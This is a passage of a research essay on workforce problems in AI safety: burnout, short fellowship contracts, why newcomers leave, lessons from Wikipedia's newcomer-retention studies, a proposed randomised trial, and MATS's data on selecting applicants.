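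Part of the explanation may be a shortage of managers. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the post that announced the residency, argues that the field needs more competent programme managers and organisation leaders but gives junior people no good way to acquire the skills. The residency's organisers had a programme to promote, but the hiring managers MATS interviewed also reported a shortage of people able to supervise others.

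In a LessWrong discussion of burnout, one participant blamed empty promises of support and community, and poor working conditions such as heavy pressure with little power, management or resources. Another had heard people justify leaving colleagues in poor conditions by saying that AI risk is an emergency and managers' time is scarce. Leaving them in those conditions does more harm than good if it saves a manager an hour a week but loses a trained employee after six months.

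The account from Constellation is one person's view of an intense environment, and its author was unsure how common these problems are elsewhere. The author planned to mentor a SPAR project in autumn 2026 that would interview people in AI safety and, where possible, their relatives, friends and former colleagues. They expected to worry less if the first ten interviews suggested these relationships were mostly fine.

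### One short contract after another

Many newcomers have to look for their next position soon after starting the current one. For example, the safety fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. A fellow who cannot afford a gap in income would need to start applying elsewhere by about Christmas. About a fifth of the fellowship alumni in Christopher Clay's dataset had done more than one fellowship.

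Bene, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who does not work in AI safety, compares this pattern to early academic careers and calls it a "gig economy". Postdoctoral researchers (people in temporary research jobs after a PhD) also lack job security, but their funding usually lasts years rather than months. Bene also questions what the high retention rates mean. Even if 80% of MATS alumni are still in AI safety, many may be moving between temporary positions.

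The MATS extension cohort gives this reading some support. About five months after it ended, three of the 18 people who answered MATS (17%) had no job, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and one had founded an organisation. Half the cohort did not answer, so the true unemployment rate could have been much higher or lower.

The fellows were already worried before the extension ended. Sixteen of them answered a survey as they were leaving, and almost all wanted to join an established safety organisation. At least 60% worried about whether they had the technical experience such employers required, how few jobs there were, or which career to pursue. Between 30% and 50% raised problems such as visas, unstable funding and the personal risk of trying to enter AI safety. Some wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option.

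Fellows were very happy with the programme itself, nobody left early, and several called it one of their best professional experiences. MATS blamed some of the later difficulties on fellows having no backup plan and finding it hard to move from a supervised programme into an industry job. It proposed to identify early the people most at risk and give them regular career coaching.

Short contracts in AI safety can pay well. The Generator Residency paid $6,000 a month and covered housing and travel. Good pay makes a gap between contracts easier to manage, but fellows still may not know which city they will live in next year or whether they will get a visa. Reapplying also takes time away from research. The applicant who logged 61 hours on seven fellowship applications could spend a similar amount of time reapplying after each programme.

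### High stakes or ordinary working conditions

People disagree about how much of the strain comes from working on a possible catastrophe. A senior programme manager told the field-builder at Constellation that burnout can be high even among people who do not work the longest hours, because anyone who thinks their work reduces existential risk always has a reason to keep working. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that the need is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". The therapists Rodriguez consulted described patients who worked frantically, crashed and started again.

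Bene thinks this explanation is partly true but flattering, because it lets people attribute their distress to the importance of their work. In Bene's view, work in AI safety may simply be like other jobs with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. To support this, Bene compares Greenberg's results with figures on academics that an AI model found.

Strain is common among early-career academics. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier studies of PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. *Suicide in Chinese Graduate Students* cites a survey by the journal Nature in which 40% of PhD students from China and 36% of those from elsewhere had sought help for anxiety or depression caused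 by their PhD. Nature also surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, and 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns.

That 51% is close to Greenberg's 45%, but Nature asked about leaving for mental health reasons, while Greenberg's figure also includes cutting back. His 54% for anxiety or worry cannot be compared with the 17% from Satinsky and colleagues either, because far more people would tick "anxiety" on a list than would meet a clinical threshold. Since Greenberg found very few people with clinical disorders, his respondents may have been in better mental health than the average PhD student. These studies don't establish whether work in AI safety is unusually harmful to mental health.

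Comparing medical students with PhD students gives a rough test of whether high stakes matter more than insecurity. In one study included in the systematic review *Psychological Outcomes and Research Engagement Among PhD Students*, biomedical PhD students had significantly more depression and anxiety than medical students. Medical students train for work in which mistakes can kill people, but they have a much clearer career path. The comparison favours Bene's view, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

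Greenberg's own results suggest the same. Hopelessness and fear of death, the problems one would most expect from thinking about extinction, were among the least common. Difficulty switching off, imposter syndrome and burnout occur in many demanding jobs. In the 2022 survey of effective altruists, the effect of involvement on mental health did not differ significantly between people focused on the long-term future and those focused on nearer problems. But global poverty and animal suffering are distressing subjects too, and fear of AI may have grown since 2022.

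Another commenter objected that academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money but similar rates of distress. The commenter argued that the subject itself must therefore contribute to the distress. Bene replied that the money has not given everyone a secure job, and that nobody has published a census of how many people in AI safety have permanent posts.

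Ordinary working conditions probably explain much of the burnout, though the stakes also make people feel guiltier about resting. Researchers could test the effect of short contracts by comparing fellows with permanent staff who do similar work. If permanent staff were just as strained, short contracts could not be the main cause.

What would help depends on the cause of the strain. Longer contracts and better managers would reduce insecurity but would not stop someone from feeling guilty about a free weekend. Guilt and fear may also be hard to reduce without reducing motivation. One reader of the survey results pointed out that the belief that causes the stress also persuades people to change careers and work hard. Greenberg thinks people can stay motivated without constant alarm. He compares them to Olympic athletes, who rest because it improves their performance, and says that fear prepares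 people for short bursts of action rather than years of work.

### Support and why coaches see few clients

The best-studied support is the CBT Lab, an online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week* describes groups of five or six that meet weekly for 90 minutes under a trained volunteer, with a clinical psychologist supervising. The course lasts eight weeks and takes about five hours a week. Participants pay what they can, which may be nothing.

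Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, followed 218 participants from the effective altruism community in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Average depression scores started between 8.6 and 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 24, where 10 is the usual threshold for probable depression. They fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points over 12 weeks. Productivity rose by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate improvement.

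People often seek help when they feel worst, so these participants might have improved without the course, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues had no control group to test this. They call their evidence preliminary and do not claim that the course caused the gains, but Rethink Wellbeing does claim this in the title of its advertisement. They also studied a cheaper version with less guidance, whose participants attended about half of the sessions on average, compared with about 81% for the standard course that year. The volunteers who lead the groups may therefore be important for keeping people involved, although participants chose which version to take.

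Individual coaches and therapists are also available, and one directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers. But one coach, after nearly five years of professional work, had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside conferences and took on fewer than half of those people. This coach does little to seek clients, so others may be busier.

Some people who need help may never hear about it. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead said the organisation advertises mainly on forums, on Slack and through groups it already knows, and struggles to reach others. It also often encounters an aversion to self-care among effective altruists, though *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* describes respondents as generally open to many kinds of help. In a 2023 survey of nearly 190 people in the movement, those who lacked support mentioned cost, not knowing where to start and difficulty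 finding a good therapist. Some felt unqualified to use the community's services because they did not work on its projects, a worry that many newcomers could share.

Others get help elsewhere. In the same 2023 survey, 55% of respondents had tried individual psychotherapy and 29% had tried coaching. The small number of enquiries to the community's coaches therefore does not show that people are going without support. Greenberg's respondents also rated therapy, medication and talking to friends and family among the things that had helped most.

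But an ordinary therapist may not understand the work. Greenberg warns that asking an anxious client to weigh the evidence for their fear can fail if the client has already studied the risk and still thinks it is high. A therapist from the field would know the subject but might also know the client's employer. One reader of a LessWrong post on psychological support warned against letting the same people serve as both a researcher's colleagues and their mental health support group.

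Fellowships could offer help before newcomers have to look for it. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes therapy or resilience sessions within fellowships, regular support within organisations and free services for the whole field, at a guessed total cost of about $300,000. Many programmes already employ community health managers, but these managers usually only have time to respond to problems. Rethink Wellbeing has considered offering its course through employers as a staff benefit. This would reach people who never read the forums, but someone between fellowships has no employer to provide it.

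## Whether these problems cause people to leave

Many newcomers find AI safety confusing or unfriendly, and some of them leave, but they may leave for other reasons. Confusion caused a departure only if the person would have stayed if the way into the field had been clearer and nothing else had changed. The same test applies to unwelcoming treatment. By this test, a departure can have more than one cause. An applicant who gives up after ten rejections without feedback might have stayed if one employer had hired her, or if one had told her what to fix. The shares of departures due to each cause can therefore add up to more than 100%.

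### Rival explanations

The first two rows of the table list the causes named in the argument about loss. The other five list alternative explanations, and each predicts something different about who leaves, when they leave and what would bring them back.

| Explanation | Who leaves | When | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty finding the way in | People without contacts in the field, including some whom an employer would have hired | During months of unexplained rejections | Specific guidance or a referral, with no new posts |
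| Unwelcoming culture | People who score as well as insiders but differ from them in background, sex or manners | Soon after bad treatment, even if they have a job | A different employer, city or social circle |
| Too few posts | People just below the cut, whatever their background | After a run of rejections, or when a grant ends | A job offer |
| Poor fit | People who do the work badly or dislike it | During or just after a first real project | Different work within the field, if anything |
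| Better pay elsewhere | People with the best outside offers | When an offer arrives or living costs rise | Higher pay |
| Changed beliefs about AI risk | Anyone, including secure and well-paid staff | After new arguments or developments in AI | Evidence that the danger is greater than they now think |
| Doubt that the field helps | Committed people who still take the risk seriously | After a scandal, or a decision they think does harm | A project whose effects they trust |

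A person's next job is often consistent with several of these explanations. A former fellow who joins an AI company's product team may have turned down a safety job for higher pay, or may never have been offered one. One LessWrong commenter has advised most junior people who worry about existential risk to take ordinary AI jobs, because safety work is crowded and mentors and funding are scarce. On LinkedIn, someone who follows that advice looks the same as someone who left for a higher salary. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask each person whether they had a safety offer when they took the job.

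Poor fit and an unwelcoming culture are also easy to confuse, since people who feel out of place may decide that they lack ability. Scores from work tests would help tell the two apart. If culture drives people out, outsiders should leave more often than insiders with the same scores. If the problem is fit, the scores should account for most of the difference in how often the two groups leave.

The timing of departures helps identify their cause only when one possible cause changes at a time. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 cut the money available to newcomers and shook many people's trust in effective altruism, so people who left that winter could have left for either reason or both. The growth in funding that Manifund expects for 2026 is a slightly better test. If a shortage of jobs is the main cause, the share of fellows who give up should fall as organisations hire more people, unless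 the money attracts new applicants just as quickly.

### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

The most obvious rival explanation is that people leave because jobs are scarce. One organisation in the 2026 interviews with experienced professionals and employers received 670 applications for a single special-projects role. But interviewees also described posts that stayed empty for months, which is odd if capable people are applying for them.

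Jobs outside AI safety can also attract hundreds of applicants. One person quit a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 to retrain in alignment on a grant. Safety organisations that rejected this person usually mentioned receiving 400 to 700 applications per job. But the same person had briefly run an AI start-up that got more than 300 applicants for each role without advertising any of them. Application counts also overstate the competition, because most people apply for several posts. If applicants send 20 applications each on average, 670 applications per post is about 34 people per post. That is still far more people than clearer guidance could help into jobs.

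Posts may stay empty because applicants have the wrong skills. Some employers found that many genuine applicants could not do the work when tested. Yet one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Both reports can be true if a good CV is a poor guide to performance, or if the promising applicants are applying for different jobs from the ones that stay empty. A special-projects role suits many generalists, while a senior research post might attract very few plausible candidates. Very few of the openings in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* suited people early in their careers, so there could easily be too many beginners and too few senior staff. Nobody has published the number of applicants, the number who passed the employer's own tests and the days each post stayed open for the same set of vacancies. These figures would show whether posts stay empty because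 nobody passes.

Employers may also be too cautious. Seven of the professionals interviewed in 2026 thought so, and some employers reportedly said openly that they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. The interviewees contrasted this with the field's willingness to take risks on grants. A reader who had worked in regulated financial services wrote that firms there mostly accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts. Caution is more reasonable where supervisors are scarce, as MATS Research found, because one struggling recruit can take up much of a senior researcher's time. If caution is the cause, employers will have finalists who passed every stage and still got no offer. Hiring some of them on short paid contracts would show whether the employers were right to hesitate.

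Poor matching means suitable people apply but employers fail to recognise them. Eight accounts from the interviews describe experienced candidates whose interviewers were still learning to assess candidates for jobs such as operations or communications. One candidate was given a work test for a different skill from the one in the job description. Several people in the field told a public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government staff are too rigid for AI safety, although public-health workers often have to act quickly on poor information. Experienced recruiters could test for poor matching by re-marking a sample of rejected applications without knowing the outcome. Rejected candidates who go on to do well in similar jobs elsewhere would be further evidence.

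The last explanation is that language models have greatly increased the number of applications employers receive. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and one met applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. Reported reading times ranged from about 30 seconds to five minutes per candidate. Reading 670 applications takes 56 hours at five minutes each. At 30 seconds each it takes less than six hours, but the recruiter has little chance of spotting an unusual but strong candidate. If this is the main problem, replacing the written first stage with a short call or a supervised test should fill posts faster, though it would not help an employer who turns people down after the final interview.

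These explanations affect the argument about loss differently. If applicants lack the skills, they leave because of poor fit or too few suitable posts. Poor matching means that employers have trouble finding suitable applicants, just as newcomers have trouble navigating the field, so evidence of it would support the argument. Beginners and generalists probably do face a shortage of posts, and better information alone would not keep most of them in the field. Poor matching and caution are more plausible explanations for empty senior posts.

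### Five accounts of leaving or turning away

The fullest account is *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020), by Richard Möhn, a software developer in southern Japan. He had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. The researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months, then two funds rejected his applications. He knew of no safety organisation that would employ him remotely, and for family reasons he did not want to move. He also thought he knew too little mathematics and machine learning. He doubted whether his research was useful, whereas he could tell when his software worked.

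Möhn said his biggest strategic mistake was chasing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 on the basics. He later thought that projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area. Good advice in 2016 might have spared him this, so navigational difficulty probably contributed. By his account, culture did not contribute, since nearly everyone he dealt with had been kind. He came back within months to coordinate applications for AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021, so at that point he did not meet the test for having left, which is a year without AI safety work.

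The former researcher who commented on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, and who wished they had given up sooner, gave poor fit as the reason. Another user asked whether they had stopped because they could not get funding or a job, or because they felt they were not good enough. The comment does not make clear which it was, and only discouragement would be evidence about culture.

In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Hyvärinen (2022) describes why she never made a serious start in the field. She was a data scientist who helped run effective altruism groups in Finland. She read two books on AI risk and took an introductory course, but could not decide whether she believed the arguments. For a while she told herself that she was not talented enough. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode convinced her that the work required a doctorate from a particular group at a top university,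 though a student who heard the same passage concluded that a motivated person did not need a doctorate. Then she saw an advertisement for a safety bootcamp that taught much of what she did daily at work. She came to see her supposed lack of talent as an excuse for not making up her mind. Clearer entry requirements would have removed the excuse, but probably would not have brought her in while she doubted the risk.

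Another writer joined an effective altruism organisation straight from university and resigned in the month FTX collapsed, burned out and disillusioned. The writer had come to think that investment in AI safety had mainly sped up AI development. For years they explained the resignation as a wish to be happy, and felt guilty about it. Then a friend suggested that the best response to AI risk might be to stop working on AI, and the writer decided that this was what they had been trying to say. An interviewer would have recorded burnout as the reason in 2023 and doubt about the field a few years later.

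The fifth person had more than nine years of work experience and wrote in 2025 about frequent rejections from effective altruism organisations. They suspected that these employers preferred applicants with a long history in the movement to those with more experience outside it, but acknowledged that they were relying only on a gut feeling and an occasional look at organisations' staff pages. The writer was still following the movement's discussions but warned that mid-career people can drift away from it professionally.

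| Person | Serious start in AI safety? | Reasons, coded by explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Möhn | Yes | Too few posts and grants; poor fit; some difficulty finding the way |
| Former alignment researcher | Yes | Poor fit, with better pay as a benefit |
| Hyvärinen | No | Doubt about the risk; mistaken ideas about entry requirements |
| Writer who resigned after FTX | Unclear | Burnout; doubt that the field helps |
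| Mid-career applicant | Unclear | Too few posts; suspected preference for insiders |

Only the first two clearly concern people who made a serious start in AI safety, and neither blames an unwelcoming culture. Other testimony supports the argument more. One professional in the 2026 interviews spoke of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand", and seven found that continuing had become unsustainable. But people who stayed report similar problems. Nanda recalls in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that pressure to think everything through for himself made him so anxious that he almost gave up, but he went on to work as a researcher at Anthropic. Linking a problem to leaving requires knowing how many of the people who stayed also had it.

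Such accounts also cannot show how common each reason is, because some leavers are much more likely to write than others. Suppose 50 people leave for better pay and one of them posts about it, while 10 leave because of bad treatment and five of them post. A reader would find five accounts of bad treatment and only one about pay, even though far more people left for better pay. The bias could equally run the other way, since someone who left because of a forum's culture has little reason to return there and explain.

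### Rejected newcomers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia records every edit, so researchers can track people who leave without saying so. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) used these records to study why the English edition had been losing active editors since 2007. They randomly sampled 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who could not see the dates read each person's first edits and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying to help, and people already making valuable contributions. The last two groups counted as desirable. A newcomer counted as surviving if they edited again between two and six months after their first session.

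The share of newcomers who were desirable stayed at roughly 80% from 2006 onwards, so poor fit did not explain the decline. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted (undone by another editor) in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The survival rate of desirable newcomers fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

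Halfaker and colleagues also compared 1,708 desirable newcomers individually, using a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of staying while holding the others fixed. A revert had a coefficient of −0.50, which multiplies the odds by about 0.61 and would lower a 25% chance of staying to about 17%. Having an article deleted cut the odds by more than half. Reverts made with semi-automatic tools seemed to do further harm, but that estimate is very imprecise. Users of Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied to only 7% of the newcomers who tried to discuss a revert, compared with 56% for editors who reverted by hand in 2010.

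The fall in survival is too large for reverts alone to explain. An extra 12% of desirable newcomers had an edit reverted in 2007. If about a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, and all of those left because of the revert, survival would have dropped by about three percentage points, but it dropped by almost 14. Deleted articles may account for some of the rest, and the regression also found a decline over time that rejection did not explain. Even the estimated effect of a revert could be too high, because reverted newcomers may have been less skilled or less committed than other well-meaning beginners. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill later reproduced some of the findings on hundreds of other wikis.

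### Trials of support for new editors

A randomised trial avoids that problem, because chance decides who gets help. The best-known one tested invitations to the Teahouse, a forum where experienced editors answer beginners' questions politely. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) reports that the first round covered 14,766 people who had registered within the previous 48 hours and made at least five edits. Software invited 11,674 of them and left out the other 3,092, chosen at random. The analysis included everyone invited, whether or not they visited the forum, so keener newcomers could not distort the result by choosing to visit.

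Invited newcomers were over 10% more likely than uninvited ones to make an edit three to four weeks later, and to make at least five edits between two and six months later. These are relative differences, so if 20% of the uninvited group had stayed, a little over 22% of the invited group would have. The p-values were 0.048 and 0.031, and four other comparisons were not significant. Neither result met the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for six tests would require. The researchers then collected a second sample, and *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) reported better retention in both the short and the long term.

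Other attempts have mostly done less.

| Support | Newcomers studied | Effect on staying |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome messages, French Wikipedia | 57,084 | None detected |
| Game-like tutorial | 1,967 | None detected |
| Newcomer homepage, 27 Wikipedias | 244,060 | None detected, though slightly more people made a first edit |
| Reply from a mentor (not randomised) | 34,073 | 22% edited an article in the next 14 days, against an estimated 20% without a reply |

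The welcome messages made no difference, even when they offered contact with a human mentor. Bayer's *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (2021) reports that the French team thought the Teahouse result might be a false positive. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports that users loved the tutorial, so satisfaction is not a reliable guide to retention. Warncke-Wang and colleagues' *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) tested the homepage, which gave beginners learning materials and suggested tasks in one place.

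The mentoring figures come from Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*. Wikipedia assigns each new account a mentor at random, but about a quarter of newcomers' questions get no answer. Zhou, Chen and Budak grouped newcomers who were alike on 164 characteristics, then compared those in each group who got a reply with those who did not. The benefit of a reply was 3.4 percentage points for questions about rules and norms, but there was no detectable effect for newcomers who did not know what to work on. These newcomers are the nearest equivalent on Wikipedia to people who cannot find a way into AI safety, and a single answer was apparently not enough for them.

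Recognising newcomers did more to keep them. Zhou and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on German Wikipedia in which 42% of newcomers who received a symbolic award were active the next month, compared with 35% of those who did not, a gap that lasted for a year. *MoodBar* (Ciampaglia and Taraborelli, 2014) also found that retention improved when beginners could report how their editing was going and get a reply. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) reports the trial closest to rejection letters, which varied the notices that new editors received after a rejected edit. The best wording depended on why the person had joined.

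Open-source software has a similar problem, since most first-time contributors to projects on GitHub never return. In 2015, Steinmacher and colleagues reviewed the barriers these newcomers face. Such a list helps in deciding what to test, but it cannot show how many people would have stayed if a project had removed one of the barriers.

### What carries over to paid, selective work

These studies make it plausible that rejection drives away some well-meaning newcomers whom a community would want. They also suggest that a friendlier form letter would help little. AI safety programmes could easily adapt the method for testing poor fit by giving raters old and new applications with the dates removed, to find out whether the programmes now turn away people they would once have admitted.

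The effects are probably not the same size in AI safety as on Wikipedia. A new Wikipedia editor may have spent ten minutes on an edit and loses nothing by leaving, while a fellowship applicant may have given up a salary and studied for months. That commitment could make the applicant harder to discourage, or it could make a rejection hurt more. Wikipedia editors are also volunteers, so pay and job security hardly affect whether they stay.

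The biggest difference is that Wikipedia has no limit on the number of editors, so a newcomer who stays does not take anyone else's place. If advice helps one applicant win a fellowship in AI safety, another usually misses out. A trial could then find that advice improves retention among those who receive it, even though the field ends up with the same number of people.

### A trial for AI safety

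A trial would have to vary guidance, welcome and paid places independently to separate the causes. Several fellowships could pool the applicants they narrowly rejected and, with their consent, assign them at random to four groups. The first would get the usual rejection letter. The second would also get specific feedback, a list of suitable openings and an adviser. The third would meet regularly in small groups with a friendly researcher but get no career help. The fourth would get six months of paid, supervised work. Two years later, the organisers would check who was still in AI safety.

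Guidance would raise retention if confusion is a major cause, and the friendly group would raise it if people leave because they feel unwanted. If only the paid places made a difference, scarcity would be the better explanation. Someone who turned down a paid place would probably be leaving for another reason, such as pay or a change of belief. To find out which, interviewers from outside the field should ask everyone about outside offers, their view of AI risk and how others treat them every few months, starting before the decision. This would record people's reasons before they left and settled on an explanation.

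By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 350 people in each of the first three groups to detect a rise in retention from 30% to 40%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, as small as the effect of a mentor's reply on Wikipedia, would take about 6,500 people per group, which is probably not feasible. Paid places should have a larger effect if scarcity matters, and about 90 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. At $20,000 each, 90 places would cost $1.8m and would also require supervisors' time.

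The trial could not measure how harassment affects departures, because nobody can assign people to be harassed. That evidence has to come from confidential interviews and from comparing workplaces. People who never apply would need a separate study. Guided applicants might also only take posts that other near misses would have filled, in which case guidance would change who left but not how many. The organisers would have to account for this displacement, perhaps by offering guidance to every near miss in some randomly chosen cities or application rounds and to none in others. They could then compare the total number of people who entered the field and stayed.

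## Whether those who leave would have contributed

A newcomer's departure is a loss to the field only if she would have done more than whoever takes her place. Some people doubt that this is often the case. They think the difficulty of getting in mostly drives out people who would not have contributed much, so making entry clearer and friendlier would mainly retain those people.

### The filter argument

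The argument has four steps:

1. AI safety work is hard, and few people can do it well.
2. Persisting through rejection, confusion and uncertain pay takes the same qualities as the work.
3. Most of those who persist can therefore do the work, and most of those who give up cannot.
4. Attrition therefore costs the field little, and removing obstacles would mainly keep weaker people in.

The work seems slow to learn. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning begin by proposing some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers need about five years before their work is plausibly useful. He called these impressions tentative, and a researcher who replied thought the newcomers' ideas were reasonable research topics. But Wentworth trained about a dozen people at MATS in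 2022 and estimated that the programme saved the median participant about three years. If one summer of training can save that much time, some of those who give up may have lacked teaching rather than ability.

The rarity of talent also makes it more harmful to lose a capable newcomer. People who compare alignment funding to venture capital assume that the best few researchers produce more than everyone else combined. If they are right, losing one of those few does more harm than keeping several weak researchers. A defender of the filter then has to show that it almost never removes the best people, which is harder than showing that it raises the average quality of those who stay.

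Persistence matters in research, which can go months without a result, so someone who quits after three rejections might also quit after three failed experiments. But people usually learn something from a failed experiment and nothing from a standard rejection letter, and their ability to keep applying also depends on savings, visas and family.

A similar argument about founders is that great ones succeed without help. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS replies that the start-up programme Y Combinator has helped produce some great companies. He adds that without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that let MATS grow.

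Even a filter that works can lose many good people. In an invented example, 20 of 100 newcomers could do excellent work, and the obstacles drive out eight of them and 48 of the other 80. The share of excellent people among those who remain rises from 20% to 27%, but the field has lost 40% of its best newcomers. If there are ten places and employers always choose well, the 12 excellent people who remain can fill them all and the loss does no harm. If there are 20 places, or if employers often choose badly, the loss of the other eight matters. The harm therefore depends on how closely the obstacles track ability, how many places there are, and how well employers choose.

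### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The best public data on selection come from MATS, which analysed its own applications in May 2026. Fellows work in streams, each run by one or more mentors with their own research topic. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 cohort.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
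| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS put the other 63 applicants its mentors had ranked, the near misses, on a waiting list. It could have increased its offers by half and still taken only ranked applicants.

A language model carried out the first screen, removing people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research and drew about three-quarters of applicants, the overall score was a weighted sum:

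- Research skills counted for 50%.
- Technical execution counted for 35%. Half of this was machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics.
- Soft skills counted for 15%.

MATS also reduced the research-skills score of applicants whose experience was not directly relevant to the streams they wanted. Applicants with experience in an adjacent area kept 85% of the score, and those from a distant area kept 60%. On the four-point scale, an outstanding researcher from a distant field could lose 0.8 points from the overall score. This may be a sensible way to choose people who can start quickly, but it means that a low score can reflect a change of field as well as a lack of research ability.

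About 600 people advanced on their score, and others got in by special routes. They then applied to streams, which ranked them using work tests and interviews. Applicants could choose several tracks. Offers went to 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track, 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, and 2.2% of those who chose compute infrastructure.

In the discussion under his post, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Transformer's article on the field's insularity compared the programme's admission rate to Harvard's. Because MATS was much easier to enter in 2022, a rejection then was a much worse sign about an applicant than a rejection is now.

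### Persistence, money and contacts

The results for returning applicants seem at first to support the filter argument. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, by MATS, reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers. Among empirical applicants at the final stage, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS says the gap narrows at this stage. The ratio does fall, from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grows slightly, from 9 to 11 percentage points, so mentors still seem to prefer returning applicants.

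Persistence may not be the reason. People who came close the first time are more likely to try again, people who have applied before may write a better application, and some will have improved since. MATS did not record which cohort people had applied to before or how far they had got, so it could not separate these explanations. The figures also exclude people who gave up after one rejection, and the dispute is about how capable those people are.

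The same figures weaken the filter argument. Of the 188 ranked applicants whose history MATS knew, 86 (46%) had applied before, and most of those had presumably missed out. If they had treated their first result as a verdict on their ability, a large share of the people mentors now want would have been missing from the pool.

Nobody has compared applicants' savings with their research ability, but some selectors reward behaviour that savings make easier. More than 700 people applied to the first cohort of the Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals. Jacob, one of its organisers, later advised rejected applicants to mention "costly signals" of commitment, such as running a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. A reading group takes only some weekends, but selectors who reward unpaid leave partly reward wealth.

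Jacob also thought that most unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed the field's priorities, which people learn gradually by reading many sources, though he doubted that this would take very long. He was sure that the organisers had rejected a handful of people because they misread how those people presented their backgrounds.

Applicants with contacts in the field are much more likely to succeed at the selection stage. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of everyone else. Many people with such a referee will have already worked in the field, so this partly measures experience. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined mentors' ratings of fellows in the previous cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee in the field averaged 7.65 out of ten, and the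 54 without one averaged 7.31. For the 59 fellows with full data, reviewers' scores predicted mentors' ratings just as well without information about the referee. Contacts may reflect a small difference in performance, but these results don't suggest that applicants without them would do much worse.

Research outside AI safety also casts doubt on whether the usual credentials identify the right people. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American programmes that train doctors as researchers. None of their applicant measures predicted performance in the programme or later research effort, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* describes evaluators of entrepreneurs' projects who gave more weight to past achievements after selection became stricter. Some previously successful entrepreneurs then put less effort into their projects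 and submitted marginal ones, while the evaluators passed over newcomers who may have had good ideas. AI safety fellowships have also become much stricter, so their selectors could make the same mistake.

### Do selection scores predict later work?

Several of MATS's analyses compare applications with what fellows did afterwards. They cover earlier cohorts because mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows at the time.

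MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used everything available from the applications to predict mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, although two of its three figures are higher. Even these figures may overstate how well applications predict ratings, because MATS used at least seven predictors in the two later cohorts, and with so few fellows, seven meaningless predictors would explain at least a tenth of the variation by chance. MATS concluded that it could probably spot people who were unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions among the top fifth were "largely guesswork".

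MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the coding test scores of applicants who passed the mentors' bar with those of applicants who did not. When one applicant from each group was paired, the one who passed had the higher score in 70% to 78% of possible pairs, depending on the cohort. But among fellows, test scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). MATS takes this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants.

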